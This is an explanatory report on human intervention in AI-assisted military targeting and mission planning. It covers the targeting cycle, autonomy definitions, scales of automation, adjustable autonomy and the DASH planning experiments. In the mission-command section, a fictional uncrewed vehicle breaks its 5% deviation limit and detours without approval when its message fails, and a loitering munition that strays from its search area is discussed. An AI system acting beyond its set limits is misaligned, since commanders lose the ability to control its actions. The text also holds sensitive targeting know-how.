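# Human Intervention in AI-Enabled Mission Planning and Weapons Use: Degrees, Methods and the Cost in Time

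## How a strike is planned and carried out, and where people can step in

Armed forces use artificial intelligence (AI) to draft plans, to find and rank targets, and to guide weapons. An intervention point is a moment at which a person can set, approve, change or stop what a machine does in an operation. These points range from years before any fighting, when engineers decide how a weapon will recognise its target, to the last seconds before impact. People who intervene later usually know more about the particular target but have less time to think. Commanders also care that a human check can slow tempo, the rate at which a force completes cycles of sensing, deciding and acting.

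### The targeting cycle

Targeting means choosing and ranking targets and deciding what to do about each one. Alliances and national forces write manuals for it, such as NATO's *Allied Joint Doctrine for Joint Targeting* (2021). The US Joint Chiefs of Staff's *Joint Publication 3-60* (2018) describes a cycle of six phases, which staffs can run partly in parallel and repeat during an operation. In April 2026, the Pentagon approved a new version of this doctrine that opens the way to more AI in designating targets, according to internal documents seen by Bloomberg and relayed in *USA : le Pentagone révise sa doctrine de ciblage militaire* (Amoussou, 2026).

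In the 2018 edition, the cycle starts with the commander's aims. The commander issues guidance on priorities, the criteria for identifying a target, the actions units may take, and who else may validate targets or approve the target list. Later decisions depend heavily on this guidance, because people who must act fast can only apply limits that someone has already written down.

The next step is target development. Analysts study the enemy as a set of connected systems to work out which part matters most and which is easiest to damage. Suppose the commander wants to ground an enemy air force. The analysts would look at its runways, fuel, munitions, maintenance areas and personnel, and might settle on a fuel depot. They would then gather intelligence on the depot in an electronic folder and choose aimpoints, the exact spots a weapon should hit.

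The depot may then go through two checks with similar names. Vetting checks the intelligence behind a target, in this case whether the site is a military fuel depot and whether civilians also depend on it. In the US system vetting is optional. The commander asks the intelligence agencies for it when there is a high risk that analysts have misread the target or that it also has a civilian use. The Joint Chiefs of Staff advise against vetting every target, since that would strain the agencies and draw effort away from the risky cases. The agencies' answers do not bind the commander, who can still order the strike.

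During validation, a board or similar body checks that striking the target is consistent with the commander's aims and guidance, the law of war and the rules of engagement, which are the orders on when and how units may use force. A target that passes goes on the joint target list, or on a restricted list if there are conditions on striking it, such as a ban on cluster munitions. Hospitals, schools and other protected sites belong on a separate no-strike list. The air, land and sea commanders nominate targets from the joint and restricted lists, and the staff merge the nominations into one draft list in order of priority. If it holds more targets than the force can attack in the period, planners draw a cut line across it.

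In the third phase, specialists work out which weapon, and how many, would have the desired effect on the depot, a task known as weaponeering. They also estimate collateral damage, meaning harm to civilians and nearby property. Computer models supply some of these figures, but under the doctrine nobody may authorise a strike based on the figures alone. If the expected harm exceeds a set threshold, the decision moves up to the Secretary of Defense or the President.

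The commander then approves, rejects or amends the draft list, and the staff send orders to the units, which plan their own missions. Before anyone fires, people confirm the target's identity and location and check whether hitting it would still serve the plan. The Joint Chiefs of Staff group this preparation, the weapon's release and its flight into a single phase. Separating them makes sense when considering human control, because the operator may be unable to contact the weapon after release.

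The last phase is assessment. Analysts estimate the damage, check how well the weapon performed, look for civilian harm and recommend whether to attack again. Mistakes here carry over into the next round. For example, if analysts wrongly report that the depot survived, the commander may order a second strike on it.

### Deliberate and dynamic targeting

The fuel depot is a case of deliberate targeting, in which the staff know of a target beforehand and plan the attack on it. Dynamic targeting deals with targets that appear or change status during an operation, too late to be included in the plan. In practice, that usually means within the current 24 hours. The US Air Force's *Air Force Doctrine Publication 3-60, Targeting* warns against equating deliberate targeting with fixed targets and dynamic targeting with mobile ones. Planners can schedule attacks on most mobile targets, and a fixed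 target such as a bridge may need dynamic targeting if enemy troops reach it sooner than expected and the ground commander wants it destroyed at once. For "on-call" targets, the staff prepare an attack in advance and then wait for the target to appear.

Dynamic targeting has six steps: find, fix, track, target, engage and assess. The sequence is commonly called the "kill chain". The Lightning Press, a publisher of military handbooks, also applies the term to nonlethal action on its page *C-UAS Kill Chain (F2T2EA)*.

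Suppose the target is a mobile missile launcher. In the *find* step, a sensor picks up something that might be a launcher. In the *fix* step, operators point more sensors at it, confirm what it is and exactly where, and estimate how long it will stay exposed. In the *track* step, they keep it under observation; if they lose it, they have to fix it again and perhaps find it again. People make most of the decisions in the *target* step, where they confirm that the launcher is a valid target under the law, the rules of engagement and the commander's guidance, estimate collateral damage, choose a weapon, make sure friendly forces are clear of the area, and approve the attack. In the *engage* step, a commander or controller passes the order to a unit, and the unit fires. In the *assess* step, someone takes a first look at the result.

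The same legal standard applies to the launcher as to the fuel depot, though the launcher's folder will contain less information. The biggest difference is the decision window, the time a person has to decide before the choice no longer matters. In a hypothetical case where the launcher will drive off in ten minutes and the missile needs four to arrive, the people involved in the *target* step have six minutes in total.

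When time is short, forces can carry out steps at the same time or give the authority to attack to whoever has the best view of the situation. An aircraft that carries both sensors and weapons can sometimes complete the first five steps by itself, with a much shorter approval process. Above all, the Joint Chiefs of Staff advise making as many decisions as possible in advance, through clear guidance on which urgent targets matter and how much risk is acceptable. Commanders therefore make much of the human judgment in a fast strike days earlier, before they know which launcher will appear or who will be near it.

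### Software that advises and weapons that select

AI enters this process in two forms. One is the decision-support system, software that gathers data and proposes targets, plans or weapons for people to decide on. Examples include the US military's Maven software and the tool that Tucker (2026) describes in *Agentic-AI tool aims to give US commanders new target options ‘within seconds’*. "Agentic" means that the tool relies on software agents, which are programs that carry out multi-step tasks with little prompting. A decision-support system does not release weapons, but it can still heavily influence a strike because people choose among the options it presents.

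The US Department of Defense, in *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), defines an autonomous weapon system as one that, after activation, "can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator". The 2012 definition used the phrase "human operator". Human Rights Watch (2023) noted that the new text drops "human" but defines an operator as a person, so the change does not let one machine count as the operator of another.

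The Department of Defense defines selecting a target as identifying an individual target, or a specific group of targets, for engagement. If an operator makes that selection and the weapon is meant to attack only what the operator selected, the weapon is semi-autonomous, even if it tracks possible targets, points them out to the operator, times the shot and steers itself to the target. A "specific group" must be a particular set of targets, such as one formation of enemy tanks, rather than a type of target, such as a model of tank. The same missile could therefore be semi-autonomous when an operator sends it against the tanks now crossing a given bridge, and autonomous when the operator sends it to search an area for any tank of a certain model.

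The department's directive covers only weapon systems, so its testing and review requirements do not apply to software that only advises. A decision-support system can propose a target, an officer can accept it with a click, and a semi-autonomous missile can complete the attack. Under the definition, a person selected the target, even though that person may have contributed very little. More broadly, Tan (2026) observes in *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* that there is still no agreement on what "autonomous weapons" means.

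### In, on and out of the loop

Public discussion of these systems relies on three labels. With a human *in* the loop, the machine cannot take a given step until a person approves it. With a human *on* the loop, the machine takes the step by itself while a person watches and can stop it. With a human *out of* the loop, the machine takes the step and no person can approve or stop it at the time. Some writers add further labels, and others prefer graded scales. The labels do not match the US categories exactly. A weapon that picks its own targets under human supervision has a human on the loop, but the Department of Defense still counts it as autonomous.

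Fighter pilots fire the AMRAAM (advanced medium-range air-to-air missile), which dates from 1991, at other aircraft. The pilot picks out an aircraft on the fighter's radar, establishes by various means that it is hostile, and fires. The missile then flies to a set region of the sky, switches on its own radar, picks up the aircraft and calculates the best path to hit it.

Whether the AMRAAM missile has a human in the loop depends on what the loop covers. The pilot is in the loop for the attack as a whole, having chosen the target and fired, but not for the missile's final approach. The example comes from an essay in Providence, an American magazine on religion and foreign policy, and reappears in *What does having a person “in the loop” actually mean?*, a training card made with Dstl, the British defence ministry's science laboratory. The card also shows how loose the labels are. It describes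 a human in the loop as someone whose input the system needs at every stage, and the AMRAAM would not meet that description because nobody contributes to the last stage.

The US directive, by contrast, counts such homing missiles, which lock on to a target after launch, as semi-autonomous if crews follow procedures that maximize the likelihood that the seeker, once switched on, will detect only the targets the operator selected. The classification therefore depends partly on how the pilot fires. The pilot's choice of target takes effect only if the missile's radar finds the aircraft the pilot meant to attack.

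The same terms have another meaning in planning. *Human-On-the-Loop* (Verney and Vinçotte, 2021), by two retired French air force officers working for Airbus, applies them to command decisions. In its scheme, a commander is in the loop when software helps with the information but the commander still develops the options and picks one. A fighter crew is on the loop when AI works out the solution and the crew can veto it or choose another. The paper would leave people out of the loop only in exceptional cases defined beforehand, such as defence against incoming missiles. A pilot firing an AMRAAM could therefore be on the loop for the plan, in the loop for the launch and out of the loop for the missile's final approach, all on one flight.

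A promise to keep "a human in the loop" therefore means little unless the speaker says at which step. The essayist in Providence recalls defence officials repeatedly making this promise to audiences as if it were Pentagon policy, which it has never been for weapons in general. The essayist knows of one such commitment, in the 2022 Nuclear Posture Review, which covers the President's decisions to begin or end the use of nuclear weapons. The essayist also objects to the metaphor itself, because it encourages people to take the machine's task as given and then find a place for the person. It would be better to settle first what people need to decide and then ask where a machine can help.

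### The intervention points in order

The table is organized around the people involved and what they can still change. It begins well before the targeting cycle because design and testing determine much of what a weapon can do. The times are rough orders of magnitude, and some weapons and operations will fall outside them.

| Intervention point | Who intervenes | What they can change | Time they typically have |
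|---|---|---|---|
| Design and testing | Engineers, testers, lawyers, senior officials | What the machine can recognise and attack, how operators can switch it off, whether forces receive it at all | Months, often years |
| Rules of engagement | Political leaders, commanders, legal advisers | What forces may attack, where and under what conditions, and who must approve | Months before an operation, hours for an urgent change |
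| Planning | Commanders and their staffs | Aims, priorities, and the choice among courses of action (the candidate plans) | Months for plans made in peacetime, hours during operations |
| Target approval | The commander or a delegate, with advice from lawyers and intelligence staff | Whether to accept, restrict or reject a target, or wait for better intelligence | Hours or days in deliberate targeting, minutes or less in dynamic targeting |
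| Release | Pilot, crew or weapon operator | Whether to fire, wait or hold fire | Seconds, sometimes minutes |
| Flight | An operator with a working link to the weapon | Whether to redirect the weapon or call off the attack; without a link, nothing | Seconds for most missiles, longer for slow weapons |
| Assessment | Analysts and the commander | Whether to strike again, and what to correct in the target lists and guidance | Hours or days |

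## Scales for the degree of human involvement

The labels in, on and out of the loop sort human involvement into three grades. Engineers had a finer scale decades before the debate about AI in weapons. In *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators*, Sheridan and Verplank (1978) studied how people remotely operate underwater vehicles to find and recover objects. They described ten levels of automation, in which a computer does anywhere from a little of this work to nearly all of it. Sheridan's later book, *Modeling Human–System Interaction*, presents the list as a reply to the popular idea that a system is either automated or not.

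### The ten levels

| Level | Who does what | The person's position |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The person does the whole job, up to handing it to the computer to carry out | Decides |
| 2 | The computer works out the options | Decides |
| 3 | The computer works out the options and suggests one, which the person can ignore | Decides |
| 4 | The computer selects an action, which the person may or may not carry out | Decides |
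| 5 | The computer selects an action and carries it out if the person approves | Approves |
| 6 | The computer selects an action and tells the person in time to stop it | Can veto |
| 7 | The computer does the whole job and always reports what it did | Learns afterwards |
| 8 | The computer does the whole job and reports only if asked | Learns afterwards, on request |
| 9 | The computer does the whole job and reports only if its program determines that the person should know | May learn afterwards |
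| 10 | The program determines whether to do the job at all, and whether to report it | May never learn |

At level 5 the machine acts only if a person approves, while at level 6 it acts unless a person vetoes the action in time. If the operator of an automated missile battery looks away or the radio link fails, the battery holds its fire at level 5 but shoots at level 6. At level 7 the person can no longer prevent the action and can only hear about it afterwards. Level 5 therefore has a human "in the loop", level 6 has a human "on the loop", and from level 7 upwards the human is "out of the loop".

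Level 6 covers both an operator who has an hour to object and one who has two seconds. Sheridan and Verplank wrote that the computer informs the person "in plenty of time" to stop the action, but when Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens restated the scale in 2000, they wrote of a "restricted time to veto".

### Two scales for military use

In *Guidelines for the human control of weapons systems*, Sharkey (2018) adapted this kind of scale to weapons and judged each level. Noel Sharkey chairs the International Committee for Robot Arms Control, which campaigns against autonomous weapons, and he wrote the paper for states discussing these weapons at the United Nations.

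At Sharkey's level 1, the ideal, a person deliberates about a target before starting any attack. At level 2, a program lists targets and a person chooses among them. Sharkey would accept this if the person has the time and attention to consider whether each target is lawful and worth attacking. Sharkey considers the other three levels unacceptable. At level 3, the program selects a target and a person must approve it, which encourages automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output even when other evidence contradicts it. At level 4, the attack goes ahead unless a person vetoes it within a limited time. Sharkey considers this default contrary to the law's presumptions in favour of civilians. At level 5, the program selects the target and attacks without human involvement.

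Sharkey therefore rejects an arrangement that most people would describe as having a human in the loop. The difference between levels 2 and 3 can also be small. Sharkey warns that if the program ranks its list, a hurried operator may take the target at the top, which amounts to approving the program's choice, as at level 3.

Five conditions accompany the levels. The commander or operator should know the situation in the target area when the attack starts, be able to notice and react to changes, take an active mental part in the attack, have enough time to deliberate, and have a means of stopping the attack quickly. These conditions concern what the person can do, which the level number alone does not indicate.

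*Losing the Loop* (Annett and Giordano, 2026) sets out the second scale, which has five levels running from software that assists to systems that act on their own across complex environments. The Institute for National Strategic Studies (INSS) at the US National Defense University published the paper in April 2026, but Annett and Giordano write in their own names and not for the university.

| Level | What the system does | The person's role | Main risk | What people must do |
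|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Assistive | Gathers data, finds patterns, makes recommendations | Decides directly | Overconfidence in the output | Interpret and check the output |
| 2. Advisory | Ranks options, predicts outcomes, shapes courses of action | Keeps the main authority but relies on the software | Too few options, and bias from the start | Question the assumptions and the model's logic |
| 3. Supervisory | Carries out limited tasks and adjusts within set bounds | Oversees and can intervene | Passive monitoring | Intervene at set points and hold compulsory reviews |
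| 4. Conditional | Selects and acts by itself within defined missions | Exercises authority earlier, in design and authorisation | Responsibility spread across many people | Build in ethical limits and a means of holding people to account |
| 5. High autonomy | Adapts and directs its own actions in complex environments | Has no oversight at the moment of action | Unclear responsibility, escalation, loss of command | Test before use, set limits in doctrine, keep institutional control |

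Annett and Giordano argue that risk grows when people engage less, and that more autonomy does not by itself make a system more dangerous. Their table therefore gives a remedy for every level, including the two at which Sharkey would forbid a weapon. At level 4 they allow people to exercise authority through design and authorisation, whereas Sharkey wants a person to think about the particular target at the time of the attack. The model is a proposal, and Annett and Giordano report no experiment on how people perform at each level.

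It also mixes different kinds of work. A level 3 system "carries out limited tasks", which could be steering a vehicle around a ditch or firing at a truck. Seven months earlier, the same two researchers had warned against this kind of confusion in *Autonomous Artificial Intelligence in Armed Conflict* (Annett and Giordano, 2025), pointing out that a system can perform particular functions autonomously without being autonomous as a whole.

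### Four functions instead of one level

In *A Model for Types and Levels of Human Interaction with Automation* (2000), Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens split the scale up. They observed that the ten levels mostly describe choosing and acting, which come at the end of a task. Before that, someone or something has to acquire information and analyse it. They therefore proposed rating four functions separately, each from low to high:

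- **Acquiring information.** At a low level the machine points a sensor where a person wants it. At a high level it filters the data and the person sees only what passes.
- **Analysing it.** A simple aid might project an aircraft's track a few minutes ahead. A more advanced one combines many measurements into a single score.
- **Choosing.** This is the part that the ten levels describe best, from offering options to selecting one without asking.
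- **Acting.** The rating depends on how much of the physical work the machine does.

Two invented systems show the difference this makes. The first searches drone video, satellite images and intercepted communications and gives an officer a ranked list of possible targets. The second is a loitering munition, a weapon that circles over an area until it finds a target and then dives into it. This one sends its operator a picture of the target and waits for approval before diving. The ratings are also invented.

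| Function | Target-proposing system | Loitering munition |
|---|---|---|
| Acquiring information | High: software collects and filters data from many sources | Medium: the operator draws the search area and the munition scans it with its camera |
| Analysing it | High: software combines the data and scores each site | Medium: software labels a vehicle as a missile launcher, and the operator can compare the label with the picture |
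| Choosing | Medium: software ranks the targets and the officer picks | Fairly high: software selects one vehicle and waits for a yes |
| Acting | Low: people write the order and another unit fires | High: after approval the munition steers and detonates by itself |

Both systems have a human in the loop, because neither attack can go ahead until a person agrees, but the two people do very different jobs. If the officer receives 60 proposals in an eight-hour shift, there are eight minutes for each. The officer must judge intelligence that someone else's software has condensed, and never sees the sites the software filtered out. The officer can, however, ask an analyst for more evidence, and other people handle the order before anyone fires.

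The munition's operator might wait an hour for a single request and then have 20 seconds before the vehicle disappears under trees. The operator can see the target area live and may notice a bus pulling up alongside, but has no time to consult anyone, and nobody else reviews the approval before the munition dives. A force could improve the officer's check by cutting the number of proposals or giving the officer access to the raw sources. Neither would help the operator, who needs a sharper picture and a way to call off the dive.

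### Changing the level during a mission

Under adjustable autonomy, a system's rating changes during a mission, unlike the fixed ratings described so far. A drone might search by itself while its communications link is good and the area is empty, then wait for instructions once civilians appear.

In *Is Human-On-the-Loop the Best Answer for Rapid Relevant Responses?*, an essay for a NATO air power centre, Cowen and Williams (2021) propose such a scheme for commanding and defending against hypersonic weapons, which leave people almost no time to decide. Except when the available time is close to zero, they prefer "management by consent" (approval mode) to "management by exception" (veto mode), because having to consent keeps the operator engaged.

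The essay also describes a danger when a person takes over from the system. An uncrewed boat with seaweed around its propeller may increase engine power to hold its speed. If the display shows only the speed, the operator won't notice the problem until the engine can no longer compensate, and must then deal with a fault that has been growing for some time. Cowen and Williams want the system to show that it is compensating, and to reduce its automation in stages with clear warnings. An operator who takes over without this information has the authority to intervene but little idea what to do.

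A commander can set rules beforehand for changing the level of human involvement, an operator can change it during the mission, or the machine's program can change it automatically. The operator knows the current situation but may be too busy to reassess the level. The commander has more time to decide but knows less about what will happen. The program can switch levels instantly, but only in response to what its sensors detect and its designers anticipated.

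Annett and Giordano propose adjusting autonomy to the mission and its risk, with deeper human involvement when the risk is high and more autonomy when time is short. They also propose mandatory human checkpoints at defined thresholds for escalation. Risk and urgency can conflict, as when a mobile launcher is parked beside a school and about to leave, so someone has to decide in advance which takes priority.

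When a machine hands a decision back to a person, the force may lose time or miss a target, but when it takes a decision away from a person, the force loses a check that a commander wanted. There is a good case for letting machines lower their own autonomy freely but raise it only when a person orders this or has already specified the conditions.

### The case against single scales

A single number for the level of automation does not show which functions the machine performs, and the choice of functions affects how well people do their part. *Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload* (1999) reports an experiment in which thirty people worked on a simulated control task with different parts automated. When the automation worked normally, people gained most from having the computer carry out the chosen actions. When it failed, people who had not been carrying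 out the actions themselves recovered less well. Results were worse when person and computer generated options together than when either did so alone.

The four-function grid is also a rough guide. Jamieson and Skraaning, who study how people work with automation, agree with a colleague's criticism that models of types and levels may not describe how operators behave in complex real systems. Wilson, Swana and colleagues (2026), in *Humanwashing*, list further differences, such as whether the machine makes its suggestion before or after the person forms a view, and how much of their information is the same. They also distinguish two meanings of "loop". Someone kept in the loop by colleagues receives information and normally need not act on it, while the operator in a control loop can change what the machine does. An officer who receives a copy of every strike report is in the loop only in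 the first sense.

Another objection is that scales count approvals without measuring their quality. DiNapoli (2026), a US Army lawyer, argues in *The End of the Loop* that the loop labels do not distinguish a person who understands the evidence from one who presses "fire" whenever a light comes on. DiNapoli wants the Department of Defense to stop using the labels. The ten levels have the same gap. A unit that approves 200 targets at two seconds each and one that approves 20 after studying each for half an hour would both be at level 5. Experiments are needed to measure how often such checks catch mistakes.

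DiNapoli also objects that focusing on the person at the controls draws attention away from design. In 2017 the US destroyer *John S. McCain* hit an oil tanker near Singapore, and ten sailors died. People were steering the ship, so it would have scored low on any scale of automation. Its touch-screen system let one station take over steering from another. Control moved to a different station by accident, and the crew became confused about who had it. The Navy first blamed the crew, but US accident investigators found that the design had made the crew's errors more likely.

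Simple categories are useful because commanders and lawyers have to give instructions that other people can follow. An officer with six minutes to deal with a mobile launcher has no time to fill in a grid, and lawyers need categories to which they can attach duties. Amoroso and Tamburrini (2019) use a slightly modified version of Sharkey's levels in their proposed "if-then" rules. The "if" part describes the mission, the place and how the weapon will perform its task, and the "then" part sets the level of human control that the law should require. Such a rule would be hard to write without a short list of levels. Diplomats also have reason to like simple terms. *Filling the Empty Box*, a commentary from the European Society of International Law (ESIL), defends the phrase "meaningful human control" partly because it is easy to understand and vague enough for states with different positions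 to accept.

This is a good reason to keep using categories in orders and rules, although they still leave out details. A short instruction can still be specific. "Veto mode for the choice of target, at least 60 seconds, with live video" fits on one line and gives the operator far more information than "human on the loop". Designers and testers have months, so they can use the full grid to work out whether 60 seconds is enough.

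### From controlling to commanding

Some researchers think the idea of control is itself the problem. The term "meaningful human command" goes back to Devitt's *Meaningful Human Command* (2023), which proposed "advance control directives", in which a commander would specify beforehand what an autonomous system may do in a range of situations. These resemble advance care directives, in which patients state what treatment they would accept if they could no longer speak for themselves.

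Hepworth, Assaad and colleagues (2026), in *Meaningful Human Command*, base the term instead on mission command, a philosophy with Prussian roots that NATO has adopted. Commanders state the purpose of a mission, the result they want and the risk they accept, and leave the method to subordinates. The machine would become one of those subordinates. In their view, direct human control depends on communication links that an enemy can jam, and it gives up much of the speed that makes autonomy attractive.

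A fictional evacuation illustrates the idea. A commander orders an uncrewed ground vehicle to carry a wounded soldier to a field hospital. The vehicle's software offers three routes, and the commander chooses a partly covered one and puts concealment ahead of speed. If a deviation would add more than 5% to the journey time, the vehicle must notify the commander and make a recommendation. Dust on the track slows the vehicle, adding 2–3%, so it carries on and reports the change. Then a fallen tree blocks the way. The detour would add 7%, so the vehicle messages the commander. The message does not get through, and the vehicle takes the detour anyway. The commander hears of this partway through and approves.

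Hepworth and colleagues regard this as the disciplined initiative a commander would expect from a human subordinate. On the 1978 scale, however, the vehicle moved without human intervention from level 5, where it should have waited for guidance, to level 7, where it acted and reported afterwards.

The proposal partly answers the complaint that scales hide functions. It states which work stays with the commander (purpose, priorities and limits) and which goes to the machine (the method). It does less to address the quality of human involvement. A commander can give an order as carelessly as an operator can click yes, and the concept has no measure of how well the commander understood what the machine would do with the order. The vehicle does repeat its orders back before leaving, which would catch some misunderstandings. But Hepworth and colleagues accept that mutual trust, one of the foundations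 of mission command, does not apply to machines, and that machines can work from a commander's intent only in some circumstances.

The philosopher Wood (2026) gives an argument for command without later intervention. Wood argues that someone who sets a thermostat in the morning controls the office temperature all day, even if they cannot touch the dial again. In the same way, people can control a weapon they cannot reach after launch by limiting where, when and against what it operates. This argument works only if the limits hold. In the evacuation story, the 5% limit failed when nobody could enforce it. Most people would forgive that in an ambulance, but it would be much harder to defend a loitering munition that left its search area to follow a vehicle because its software inferred that the commander wanted this.

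Devitt's directives suggest a remedy. The commander could have marked some limits as fixed and others as flexible, and specified what the vehicle should do if the link failed. The vehicle might still have taken the same detour, but the commander would have authorised it before departure.

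## Human intervention in mission planning

Commanders have more time to intervene during planning than at any later point, and a change made then can affect every strike that follows. Software already does part of the planning. *Defence AI Beyond the Headlines*, from the British defence institute RUSI, lists tools in the US military's Maven software that create, model, test and rank courses of action.

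### From aims to orders

The table lists the planning steps, from the commander's aims to the orders that units receive. Steps can overlap, and staffs often return to an earlier one.

| Step | What a person can still change | What is already settled |
|---|---|---|
| A commander states aims, limits and acceptable risk | All three | Orders from above, the law, the forces available, and the kinds of instruction the software accepts |
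| Software generates courses of action | The inputs, followed by a new run | The model, its training, and the facts in its database |
| A simulation or scoring formula ranks them | The weight given to speed, losses or civilian harm, if the software lets users adjust it | The simulation's assumptions, such as how the enemy will react |
| Staff edit the leading plans | Timings, routes, forces; they can also write a plan of their own | Which machine-made plans reached them |
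| The commander approves | Whether to accept, amend or reject a plan, or ask for others | The options that software or staff dropped earlier |
| Staff turn the plan into orders | Errors and missing details; the commander can still cancel | The main choices, and other units' preparations that depend on them |

Suppose a commander wants to ground an enemy air force within three days without cutting power to a nearby town. If the commander mentions the power supply at the start, the software can discard every plan that would cut it. If nobody mentions it until the approval meeting, every plan presented may include an attack on the substation that supplies the town. Staff can delete that attack from a plan, but the plan's other strikes may have been timed around it. It is safer to add the condition and run the software again, if there is time.

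Some of the choices that shape a plan are made outside the headquarters. For example, a developer may have decided years earlier how quickly the simulated enemy repairs a runway. A commander can easily reject a plan, but may not know about an assumption that moved it to the top of the ranking.

### The 72-hour air tasking cycle

The US military plans most air attacks in a cycle that takes 72 hours from the commander's guidance to the first flight. *Beyond Targeting* (Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco, 2026), a study for the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University, describes each stage. The cycle produces the air tasking order, which sets out the missions that aircraft will fly over 24 hours. Each order covers one day but takes three days to prepare, so staff work on about three orders at once while crews fly a fourth.

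Between 72 and 60 hours before flying begins, the staff turn the commander's guidance into a directive for air operations. They then develop and rank targets, and lock the target list with 36 hours left. By then, other planners have begun matching each target with a weapon, an aircraft that can carry it, a crew, and supporting aircraft such as escorts and tankers. These planners issue a master attack plan with about 24 hours left. The staff then add call signs, radio frequencies and refuelling times, and send out the finished order 12 hours before flying begins.

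At 65 hours, a commander who wants different priorities only has to change the guidance. At 30 hours, adding a target means taking aircraft from another mission, which affects their tankers and escorts, and then other missions that rely on the same tankers. Staff can absorb a few such changes but not dozens, and few aircraft are held back for dynamic targeting. One of the two CSET researchers saw this frustrate General Tommy Franks, the US commander in the 2003 invasion of Iraq, who had to wait three or four days to hit a couple of dozen known targets that had suddenly become priorities.

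Removing a target should be easier, but it can also fail because staff have kept much of the target information in Excel spreadsheets and PowerPoint slides, with separate copies at different commands. If new intelligence puts a building on the no-strike list while one team is still using an old copy, aircraft may attack the building even though someone corrected the list in time.

### What AI could shorten, and the data it lacks

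Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco found no AI system that manages the whole cycle, so their estimates are for software that has yet to be built. A shared database could replace the competing spreadsheets. Scheduling programs like those of parcel companies could assign aircraft to missions in minutes. With human review and corrections, that stage might take a few hours instead of the present 12 to 18. Producing the final order would take little more than pressing a button and checking the result. The researchers would leave the choice of weapons and the detailed tactics to experienced people, and use AI only to collect the information those people need.

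These changes would speed up stages that fill 60 of the 72 hours, though the study does not give a new total time. A headquarters could use the time saved to lock the target list later and let the commander see how a late change would affect other missions before ordering it. It could instead keep the same amount of human review and strike sooner, or cut the review as well. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco warn that leaders impressed by fast software may underestimate how much time and how many people difficult judgments need. Officers may also check less if they assume the software has already compared all the sources.

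According to the study, missing data are a bigger obstacle than writing the programs, and most of the missing data are about the planners' own forces. In one example, a target requires four missiles of a type that only specially qualified pilots may use. The software finds a squadron with two available pilots and two F-35s, each able to carry two of the missiles. Unless the database records those pilots' qualifications, somebody has to contact the squadron and ask. There are similar gaps in the data on spare fuel tanks and on which missiles are in a ship's working launch tubes.

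Squadrons and depots often hold these details locally and treat them as administrative records. Some are reluctant to share them because others might misread the data or find mistakes. Parcel companies have solved this problem by feeding the status of their vehicles, warehouses and workers into one system, although the study acknowledges that UPS does not deliver in contested territory. Until the armed forces do something similar, a human planner still needs to check by phoning the squadron, because a plan that assigns a missile to an unqualified pilot can look sound on the screen.

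### The DASH experiments

The US Air Force has tested planning software since 2025 in a series called DASH (Decision Advantage Sprint for Human-Machine Teaming). Software developers spend about two weeks with battle managers, who direct aircraft and other forces during combat, and build tools for one part of the battle managers' job. The battle managers then work through simulated combat problems. An experiment in May 2026, called MASH, joined three of these parts.

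| Experiment | Task | People without the tools | Tools, or people using them | Quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DASH-1, April 2025 | Work out which actions are possible and permitted | Baseline run | Decisions seven times faster; three times as many valid answers | Machine errors on a par with human errors |
| DASH-2, summer 2025 | Match weapons to targets | 3 plans in about 16 minutes | 10 plans in about 8 seconds | Officially on a par with people; some plans unworkable |
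| DASH-3, September 2025 | Generate fuller battle plans | About 19 minutes; 48% of plans workable | Under a minute | 97% workable for the best tool |
| MASH, May 2026 | All three tasks in sequence | One assignment in 50–60 minutes | Five or six in the same time, by one captain's account | No percentage published |

The DASH-1 results come from an official Air Force article, *Air Force DASH sprint pioneers human-machine teaming for faster battle management decisions* (Henley, 2025). Battle managers first worked without the new tools, then used them on similar but not identical problems. Because the run with the tools always came second, practice may explain part of the improvement, but it probably would not produce a sevenfold improvement by itself.

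*Air Force Experiments With AI, Boosts Battle Management Speed, Accuracy* (2025), the Department of War's official account of DASH-2, reports that two companies' tools each produced more than 6,000 solutions to roughly 20 problems in an hour. That is about 300 per problem and 100 a minute, far more than any staff could read. Even if the software is as accurate as people, it will produce many more bad plans in total. If, hypothetically, 30% of plans were faulty whether people or software wrote them, a staff that wrote three plans would have about one bad plan to find, while a staff given 300 by a program would have about 90.

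The faults can also be hard to spot. Major General Robert Claude, who worked on the project, said in Breaking Defense's *Air Force AI writes battle plans faster than humans can* (2025) that not all the machine-made plans were viable and that people would have to keep checking them. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Air Force Grapples with Limitations of AI* reports that one mistake was proposing infrared-guided weapons in cloudy weather. This error is not obvious from the plan itself, but an officer who knows the weapon would notice it after checking the forecast.

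Henley's *Human-machine teaming in battle management* describes DASH-3, which compared software tools with human planners and included teams from the United States, Canada and Britain. The 97% figure belongs to the best tool alone, and the article gives no figures for the others. Colonel John Ohlund, who led the project, qualified the result in Breaking Defense's *Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in ‘battle management’ experiment* (2026). The organisers had deliberately given people unfamiliar problems, including some about electronic warfare and a drifting Navy ship, and put them under time pressure. Both people and software received about 20 pages of background documents, but the best tool's developers had reformatted the spreadsheets and rewritten the text so that their program could use them.

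None of the DASH-3 tools was ready for operations, and generating plans is only one of 13 steps in the Air Force's model for producing a plan that units can carry out. The simulation did not fully include weather, so staff introduced it by hand, for instance by announcing that an airfield had closed. The experiment was therefore a weak test of whether the tools had overcome the kind of mistake seen in DASH-2. It does suggest that software can help tired or overloaded people remember the details of a long briefing. One participant, Lieutenant Ashley Nguyen, described some of the results as "about 80% solutions" and a good basis for further work.

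*Space Force integrates with Air Force in AI sprint* (Henley, 2026) describes the tools in MASH as a chain. The first recommended actions against a target, the next ranked the means of carrying them out, and the last added supporting forces to the top-ranked matches. If the first tool omits an action, the later ones would not be expected to restore it, so a person who reviews only the finished plans will not see it. Ohlund wants computers to give commanders the "highest quality menu of decisions". Analysts were still working through the data when DefenseScoop published *Air Force, Space Force combine multiple AI tools* (2026).

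### Thunderforge

The Pentagon's Thunderforge project applies similar software to much larger plans. In March 2025 the Defense Innovation Unit, which brings commercial technology into the armed forces, gave Scale AI a prototype contract (DefenseScoop, 2025). Anduril and Microsoft supply other parts of the system. The first users were to be the US commands for the Indo-Pacific and Europe. Defense One (2025) listed the intended uses as campaign development, allocating resources across a region, and strategic assessment. Drinkall (2025), in *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War*, adds that the system is designed to draft plans and orders and to wargame courses of action automatically.

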